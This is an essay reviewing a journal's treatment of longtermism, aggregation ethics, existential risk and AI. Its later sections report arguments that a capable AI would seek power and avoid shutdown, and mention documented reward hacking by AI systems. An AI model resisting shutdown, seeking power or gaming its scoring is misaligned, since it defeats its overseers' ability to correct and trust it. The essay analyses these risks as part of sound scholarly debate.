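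Malaria nets also fit Moreno's theory less neatly than her example suggests. Most children who sleep without a net don't die of malaria, so a net improves each child's chance of survival only slightly. If we compare claims before the outcome is known, a patient who will certainly die without an operation has a much stronger claim than any of those children. The case for nets depends on comparing claims afterwards, when a large distribution has almost certainly saved someone. Moreno thinks both perspectives matter but leaves open how to combine them, so it isn't clear what her donor should do if a hospital asks for the money to save one patient.

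Moreno's "sweet spot" is the near to medium term, perhaps including the next few centuries. More people will live then than are alive now, so some of them will probably have very strong claims. We also have a better chance of helping them than of helping people in the distant future. This is plausible, but she doesn't show how quickly our influence fades.

### The argument from very high stakes

Greaves and MacAskill anticipate resistance to aggregation. They argue that when the stakes are very high, and the best option neither breaks a serious moral constraint nor requires much personal sacrifice, we ought to choose something close to the best. They think any plausible theory has to explain why emergencies can override ordinary moral rules, and that this explanation will also support longtermism.

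Heikkinen (2022) replies in *Strong longtermism and the challenge from anti-aggregative moral views* that this assumes the kind of aggregation in dispute. We should lie to a murderer to save ten people, but each of the ten has far more at stake than the person we deceive. Suppose instead that letting one person die would prevent every broken nail in the history of the universe. The total harm prevented might be enormous, but someone who rejects aggregation would deny that it could justify the death. Moreno cites Heikkinen's reply with approval.

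Extinction is a harder case, because a whole life is worth much more than an unbroken nail. Heikkinen suggests, debatably, that being brought into existence is a smaller benefit than escaping extreme poverty. Bontly, in the journal's issue on the non-identity problem, denied that existence is a benefit at all. Moreno does not discuss the non-identity problem, though it matters for her measure of claims. If alignment research changes who is born, it could not have given many of the people in a bad future better lives, so their claims on us would be even weaker.

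In one of Heikkinen's examples, a donor can give money to about a thousand poor households or fund AI research with a tiny chance of helping a vast number of future people. Heikkinen thinks we should compare each person's prospects before the outcome is known, which favours the households. But if only those prospects mattered, we would have to save one known person rather than any number of people whose identities we don't know. Heikkinen therefore concedes that totals count for something, and stipulates that the AI research is not overwhelmingly better in expectation. Strong longtermists believe that it is, so the example does not refute their view on their own assumptions. Moreno's stricter view avoids this difficulty, but it leads to the coin toss between the village and the city.

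*In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* sides with the longtermists. It argues that giving weight to the stakes is compatible with caring about individuals, including future ones, and that we can have decisive reasons to do what is best even if it is not our duty. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks longtermists care only about totals, but it leaves open how to compare one strong claim with a trillion weak ones.

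### Curran's version

*Longtermism and aggregation* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Emma Curran, gives a more developed version of the argument about shared risks. Curran imagines a donor who can either save ten patients, almost certainly, or pay for AI security research. The research would halve a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. It would save 50 lives in expectation, but no outcome involves 50 deaths, because either everyone in the country dies or no one does. Curran concludes that someone sceptical of aggregation must save the ten, whether they judge the choice by people's risks beforehand or by the outcomes.

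Curran's argument also applies to a more moderate view that Moreno doesn't examine, which lets us add up harms only if they are serious enough compared with the harm on the other side. On this view, many cases of paralysis can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can. To test whether tiny risks of death count, Curran describes a man who sees a child choking across a road. He ought to cross, although there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. Curran infers that a risk this small can't compete with near-certain death, however many people face that risk.

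The hardest case for Curran and Moreno comes from Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*. A volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can either remove the danger or pay for treatment that would save one patient, Donald. Removing the danger saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but the residents are in the same position as the passengers on Moreno's ship, so her reasoning favours Donald. Most people would expect a government to protect the city.

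Curran suggests judging a whole programme of disaster protection instead of each project separately, since a large enough programme will probably save someone. At these odds, though, a government would need nearly 1,400 projects at separate volcanoes for an even chance of saving one city. Curran admits that a guaranteed rescue would take priority over even a 70% chance of saving lives unless we allow some aggregation of different people's claims.

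Curran's other reply is more convincing. We know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives when an earthquake comes, so the chance that they will help someone grows with time. We usually don't know whether our efforts to help the far future work at all. This is a good reason to prefer proven measures, but it would also support an AI safety measure that was known to work.

Curran suggests that the conflict might show what is wrong with rejecting aggregation, or that no theory can satisfy both sets of intuitions, and doesn't treat it as a refutation of longtermism. This is a better reading of the evidence than Moreno's, because her view handles the volcano case so badly. Heikkinen likewise advises longtermists to argue against views that reject aggregation rather than try to accommodate them.

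Moreno's article seems to have had little influence on this debate. Curran's 2025 article doesn't cite it, and a forerunner of Curran's article, a 2022 working paper, came out before the delayed issue containing Moreno's.

The dispute may matter less for policy than for philosophy. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. They also think democratic governments can't rely on the longtermist argument, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. This compromise is sensible, but Moreno can't easily accept it, since cost-benefit analysis also adds up benefits across different people.

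### MacAskill, Krznaric and Fisher

The journal's book reviews make a less technical case for a shorter horizon. Grace Clover, then a student of history and languages at Oxford, reviewed MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. She admired its range and optimism but objected that MacAskill treats humanity as a single person, most obviously when he compares it to a reckless teenager. Like Taurek, she thinks this overlooks that separate people have separate needs.

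Moreno also criticises MacAskill's argument that we should use less fossil fuel partly because survivors of a collapse might need it to rebuild industry. She thinks this dismisses the billions who would die in the collapse. That is unfair, because planning for survivors doesn't imply that the deaths are unimportant. She has a stronger case when she complains that MacAskill says little about reforms that would help the victims of climate change now. But his book defends a milder position than the one she attacks. He calls longtermism "a key moral priority" and denies that present and future interests must always have equal weight.

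Clover was much more enthusiastic about Roman Krznaric's *The Good Ancestor* and Richard Fisher's *The Long View*. She reviewed them together in *Existential and unknown risks for future generations (II)* (2022), an issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review that she co-edited. Krznaric wants societies to live within the limits of the natural world, an aim he calls "one-planet thriving", and rejects space colonisation as a way out of existential risk. He proposes official guardians of the future, supported by citizens' assemblies drawn at random from everyone aged 12 and over. Fisher is more interested in how people think about time, and draws on geology, religion and art. He treats longtermism as one useful perspective among several. Clover notes that he offers no concrete policies for existential risks.

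Moreno remarks that Krznaric's horizon of 100 years looks almost presentist beside the thousands or billions of years that strong longtermists consider. Clover repeats the remark but also describes the 100 years as a minimum, and if she is right, "presentist" doesn't fit.

The journal's authors generally favour thinking ahead by decades or a few centuries, with institutions that protect future people without asking the living to give up everything for them. Tremmel's proposed "future branch" of government fits this approach, as does Johannes Kattan's criticism of techno-utopian longtermism. Schmidt and Barrett look further ahead than most, to the next few thousand years. They call this "medium longtermism" and argue that it needs fewer disputed assumptions than a concern with millions or billions of years. They also point out that 20 to 35% of the carbon dioxide emitted today can stay in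 the atmosphere for thousands of years, so a horizon of a century or two is too short even for climate change.

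## How far does it deal with existential risk and AI?

The journal's main treatment of existential risk is its 2022 double issue, published in 2023 with articles from the Intergenerational Justice Prize. Its editors wrote in the introduction that research on intergenerational justice rarely connects with the literature on risk. This is surprising, because a ruined civilisation is about the worst thing one generation could leave to the next.

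### What makes a risk existential?

Ord defines existential risk by the loss of humanity's long-term potential. The editors object that people disagree about what that potential is. They say European intellectuals 800 years ago would have described it quite differently, and academics in other parts of the world today might too. They prefer to call a risk existential if it could break down human-made systems so badly that "the survivors can barely fulfil their basic needs".

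The editors and Ord define existential catastrophe differently. If a nuclear war killed most people and left the survivors close to starvation for twenty years, the editors would call it an existential catastrophe, even if the climate then recovered and the survivors' descendants rebuilt cities, science and democratic government over a few centuries. Ord would not, because humanity would have kept its long-term potential. A world dictatorship that fed and housed everyone but could never be overthrown would be an existential catastrophe only under Ord's definition.

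Basic needs are easier to assess than potential, and people with very different hopes for the future can agree on them. But the editors' definition sets no minimum duration, so twenty years of misery counts the same as permanent misery. That is a strange omission for a journal about future generations. The definition also requires survivors who struggle to meet basic needs, so read literally it excludes extinction, although the editors mention extinction in the same editorial and certainly meant to include it.

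### Ord's estimates

In the first article of the double issue, Johannes Kattan reprints Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next 100 years, taken from the 2020 book *The Precipice*.

| Cause | Ord's estimate in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | about 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 0.1% |
| All natural risks together | 0.01% |
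| All causes together | about 17% |

Ord thus attributed more than half of the total risk to unaligned AI, and considered it a hundred times more dangerous than nuclear war. These are one leading researcher's estimates from more than two years before ChatGPT came out, so they are not a current forecast. They also cover more than extinction, and Kattan points out that some would be lower if only extinction counted.

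Kattan defends printing such numbers, although they don't rest on reliable statistics, on the good grounds that phrases like "very unlikely" mean different things to different readers. Unfortunately, he writes in a note on the table that some of the estimates could easily be wrong by three orders of magnitude, which would allow a figure for AI as low as 0.01%. Ord's own caveat was much milder. He wrote that each figure could easily be three times too high or too low.

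Tolga Soydan, who reviewed *The Precipice* for the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, found it compelling but wanted better support for its numbers. He also thought Ord had neglected the possibility of a future with enormous suffering. If such a future is worse than extinction, preventing extinction could make things worse overall. Soydan applied the same argument to AI, since an unaligned system might spread into space and harm other sentient beings, if there are any. This is a serious objection to treating survival as the only goal. His complaint that Ord doesn't class climate change as a major existential risk is weaker. Soydan says climate change is existential for everyone who will die from it, but by that standard any fatal accident would be an existential risk.

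### Why nuclear war would probably not end the species

Kattan, a psychology student at Würzburg with a doctorate in bionanoscience, wants researchers to study extinction separately from other catastrophes. Biologists can define extinction precisely, but people's views of a worthwhile future depend on their values. He takes the idea from the researchers Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who proposed separate fields for extinction risks, catastrophic risks and the ethical questions they raise.

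His main example is nuclear war. The area a bomb destroys grows roughly with its yield to the power of two-thirds, because the blast spreads in three dimensions while its targets lie on a surface. A typical Russian warhead has 27 times the yield of the Nagasaki bomb but destroys only 9 times the area. Attackers would also aim many warheads at missile sites and other military targets, and might not attack South America, Africa or Australia at all. Estimates of direct deaths in the United States still range from 30 million to more than 100 million.

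Hunger would probably kill many more. Soot from the fires would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. The climate models that Kattan cites predict average cooling of about 8°C, and 20 to 30°C in some continental regions in the first year. Many countries would therefore lose almost their entire harvest. He cites a 2022 study by Lili Xia and colleagues that put the deaths from a war between NATO and Russia at about five billion within two years, or 67% of the world's population.

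On those figures, more than two billion people would survive. Some coastal and southern regions would cool by only 2 or 3°C and could still harvest part of their crops. Kattan doesn't expect radioactive fallout to kill the remaining population either. Above-ground weapons tests had released about 500,000 kilotons by 1971, compared with roughly 700,000 in the active US arsenal in 2018, and worldwide exposure stayed far below natural background radiation. The comparison somewhat understates the danger, since the tests took place over many years and mostly far from cities, but Kattan allows for considerably more fallout in a war.

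He calls the things that protect humanity from extinction "resilience factors":

- People live in many different habitats, and few disasters would make all of them uninhabitable.
- Ways of life differ too. A pandemic might never reach tribes that avoid contact with outsiders.
- Technology can prevent harm, as vaccines do, or help people live through it. Survivors of a nuclear winter could grow food under lamps.
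- Some disasters limit themselves. A very deadly pathogen runs out of people to infect.

Kattan is also optimistic about recovery, because survivors would have written records, improved crops, and metal to salvage from ruined cities. He notes that the Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, yet no major society collapsed completely and wages rose afterwards. He explains that wages rose because the plague left farmland and buildings almost untouched, so there was more land for each worker. The Black Death is therefore a poor guide to what would follow a nuclear winter, which would ruin farming for years.

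Kattan's case that extinction is unlikely is stronger than his case for recovery. He notes that the scientists who built the nuclear winter models don't predict extinction, and some expressly deny it. But he suggests that one catastrophe can make the next less likely by reducing the human activity that causes other threats. His evidence is that carbon dioxide emissions fell during the lockdowns of 2020. This shows very little, because a brief fall in emissions slows the build-up of carbon dioxide but doesn't reverse it. In the same issue, the editors take the opposite view, that interacting crises are more dangerous than their separate risks added together. Kattan admits that he considered only a few of the possible interactions.

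### Why AI is different

Kattan thinks an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities across the whole range of human thinking, could overcome almost all of these protections if it acted against human interests. Technology would help little, because the AGI could probably use it better than we could.

He doesn't go through the other factors, but the same reasoning applies to them. The variety of human habitats protects us much less against an intelligent adversary than against an undirected threat such as soot or a virus. An adversary pursuing a goal can notice where people have survived, even on a remote island, and respond to what they do.

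Kattan concludes that AGI is currently the most dangerous long-term risk and that preventing it deserves more money. Yet he gives it only a few paragraphs and spends most of the article on nuclear war, which he doesn't expect to cause human extinction. He also calls AGI "more hypothetical" than nuclear war and not very urgent in the immediate future. That judgement looks mistaken now, though many people would have agreed with it in 2022.

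Kattan's ethics are harder to reconcile with his ranking of AGI above nuclear war. He argues that the death of billions is already so terrible that the added threat of extinction can barely make preventing a nuclear war more urgent. Parfit thought almost the opposite. If Kattan is right, it isn't clear why AGI should rank higher, since he considers nuclear war the more immediate danger and thinks it could kill billions. He wants a special place on the agenda for threats with "a realistic chance of cancelling humanity forever", which makes sense only if extinction is much worse than other disasters, as longtermists believe.

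Kattan criticizes what he calls techno-utopian longtermism, which combines utilitarianism with the hope that technology will carry people beyond their present physical and mental limits. He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion lives. Kattan warns that sacrificing millions of people on this basis would encourage totalitarian values and could bring about one of the catastrophes that longtermists fear. He also worries that people who train themselves to ignore suffering nearby may become less compassionate in general.

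These are good objections to fanaticism, but not to spending more on AI safety, which Kattan himself supports. His advice on public communication is more useful. Activists who exaggerate the risk of extinction may lose credibility or drive people into despair, and a war that would kill most people in the West should be frightening enough without exaggeration.

### Akah on AI and the collapse of civilisation

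The article on AI in the second 2022 issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review is by Augustine Akah, a doctoral candidate at Kiel who already had a PhD in public policy from the University of Calabar in Nigeria. He asks how we should divide existential risks into known and unknown ones, and whether the unknown ones deserve attention. He also asks what we know and don't know about the risks from AI, whether a "super AI" could bring down civilisation, and what we should do about AI risks that we don't yet understand.

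For Akah, known risks are identifiable and have already appeared. Unknown risks are ones that people today are unfamiliar with and don't fully understand. Some are possible now but no one has imagined them, while others depend on future inventions.

He counts the use of AI in war among its known risks. A state whose AI could direct nuclear weapons at an enemy within minutes might be tempted to strike first. He also includes automated surveillance by authoritarian governments, fake videos and targeted propaganda, and technical errors such as a false alarm sent to a whole country.

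The unknown risks include brain implants that end up making people's decisions for them, and an AI that escapes human control. Akah explains the second risk with an argument from Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. Money, computing power and influence are useful for almost any goal, and an AI can't achieve its goal if someone shuts it down. So an AI that is good at planning has a reason to seek power and avoid shutdown, even if its makers gave it a harmless task.

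This is the best argument in the article, but it doesn't belong under unknown risks. Akah writes that a catastrophe people consider likely can't be unknown, because it is "in sight". Researchers had discussed misaligned AI for many years, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener described the basic problem in 1960. Akah does list nuclear war started with the help of AI as a known risk, although it has never happened.

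Akah relies heavily on authority when he discusses whether AI could destroy civilisation. He cites the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates, the physicist Stephen Hawking and several podcast guests. Their concern is a reason to look into the danger, but it doesn't show how a collapse would happen. Akah also draws a comparison with Rome, whose empire grew too large to govern. He expects a modern collapse to be worldwide because societies now depend so much on one another. This is plausible, but it would be equally true of a collapse with any other cause.

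Akah makes three main proposals. Governments should pay for research on AI safety, which he says employed only about 300 people and was funded mostly by non-governmental organisations. They should monitor AI systems for signs of danger and discuss whether to switch off any system that poses a threat. They should also raise public awareness and set up an international body, perhaps attached to the United Nations. Akah doesn't say which signs would justify a shutdown or who would have the power to order one, though he acknowledges that it would be hard to stop a profitable system.

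The article adds little to the books and interviews it reviews. Its most distinctive contribution is Akah's insistence that countries outside the West should help manage a danger that would affect everyone, a political point that discussions of AI risk often neglect. The article was also a useful introduction for the journal's readers, many of whom probably knew the subject only from the news.

The issue's editors likewise described AI risks as "largely unknown" in their 2023 editorial. They compared humanity to a crew sailing into the Bermuda Triangle, who know that ships have vanished there but not why. They likened climate change instead to a ship heading for a cliff in fog, because we know what the crash would be like but not when it will come.

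Misaligned behaviour is less mysterious now that researchers have widely documented AI systems that exploit flaws in how their work is scored instead of doing the task as intended. Akah cites a warning that misaligned systems would break into other computers to gain computing power. The documented behaviour is far milder, but it shows the same gap between what people want and what a system pursues.

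The other two articles in the issue are about different threats. Christoph Herrler argues that people alive today have human rights obligations to later generations over climate change, and that disregarding people because of when they are born is discrimination. Dominik Koesling and Claudia Bozzaro examine antibiotic resistance, which probably won't cause extinction but could kill millions of people and leave later generations vulnerable to infections that medicine can now cure.

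### Two book reviews on AI

The journal returned to AI in issue 1/2023, whose theme was young carers, with book reviews of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* and John Lennox's *2084*.

The review of Christian's book is the journal's clearest account of why it is hard to make AI do what people want. If a company trains a system to rank job applicants on data from a profession that favours men, the system will learn to favour men too. Its choices then produce more data with the same bias. Rewards can also encourage the wrong behaviour. One father in the book praised his daughter for sweeping the floor, so she tipped the dirt back out and swept it up again. It would have been better to reward her for a clean floor than for cleaning. Another approach is to let a machine infer people's goals by watching them or working with them.

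The reviewer liked the book but wanted more about the people who build AI, including whether firms have reasons to neglect alignment so that they can release products sooner, and whether a dictatorship would want the same values in its machines as a democracy. Both questions are well suited to a journal about politics and future generations, but it has not yet published an article that answers them.

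Lennox, a mathematician and Christian apologist, is more interested in surveillance and in the hope of overcoming death through technology. He rejects handing power to an all-knowing computer and thinks people should rely on God instead. The reviewer valued the religious perspective and recommended the book for use in schools. The review ends with the reassurance that very pessimistic predictions about humanity have proved wrong in the past. Those failed predictions are weak evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a correct one.

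### From AI to nuclear weapons

The next themes were peacekeeping in 2024 and nuclear risks in 2025. The publisher's overview of the Intergenerational Justice Review mentions unaligned AI under the 2022 theme, but describes the 2024 theme in terms of war and its lasting effects on society. Akah also turned to war. In *Towards a long-term peace approach*, Akah and Chaggu (2024) warn that the spread of nuclear weapons gives humanity the means to cause its own extinction. Kattan had argued in the journal two volumes earlier that a nuclear war probably wouldn't cause human extinction.

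In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Nuclear risks and long-term peacekeeping (I)* (2025), the editors ask why the public sees climate change as the defining existential risk of our time and has largely forgotten nuclear weapons. They don't mention AI. In the second 2025 issue, the editors discuss at length how new technologies and rivalries have made deterrence more dangerous, but they don't mention AI there either. Rhys Crilley's *Framing the Bomb*, an article on British media and public opinion, lists "emerging technologies" among the features of a new nuclear age.

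In the journal's second 2025 issue, Fernando Franco Castro Escobar examines why young people in Japan join antinuclear groups. Between June and September 2024, he interviewed 24 organisers in Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Tokyo, aged 11 to 33, some of whom put him in touch with others. Japanese schools teach a great deal about the atomic bombings, and pupils often meet survivors. But the interviewees thought these lessons were not enough to make people politically active, and could sometimes put them off.

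Castro Escobar interviewed only people who had joined a group, so he can't tell whether the same lessons affected their classmates differently. He acknowledges this and doesn't claim to explain why others stayed away. AI appears in his article only as a research tool. He used Whisper, a speech-recognition model, to transcribe about two-thirds of the interviews.

The journal had already published a better reason to connect the two subjects, in Kattan's discussion of giving an AI control over nuclear retaliation. Killing a country's leaders would not stop such a system, so an attacker might be less likely to strike. But false alarms were common in the Cold War, and a machine without human doubt might act on one. Kattan left open whether automation would make war more or less likely, a question that would have been a good topic for the 2025 issues.

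### How much has it published on AI?

The index of the Intergenerational Justice Review lists one research article and two book reviews with AI in their titles through the end of 2025. Issue 1/2026, the latest as of late October 2026, adds none, according to the journal's feed.

Titles alone slightly understate the coverage. Kattan's article and the review of *The Precipice* both discuss unaligned AI, and Moreno uses AI alignment research as her main example of a longtermist cause. All three pieces appeared in consecutive issues, from 1/2022 to 1/2023, out of the 28 issues since 2009. The journal has treated AI as one of several existential risks and has not made it the theme of an issue.

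The next article on AI could come from the prize. Cho and Jung's second-placed essay on the carbon footprint of using AI was not in issue 1/2026, but it may still appear, since that issue was only the first part on its theme. The essay is about the emissions that AI causes rather than the danger that AI might escape human control.
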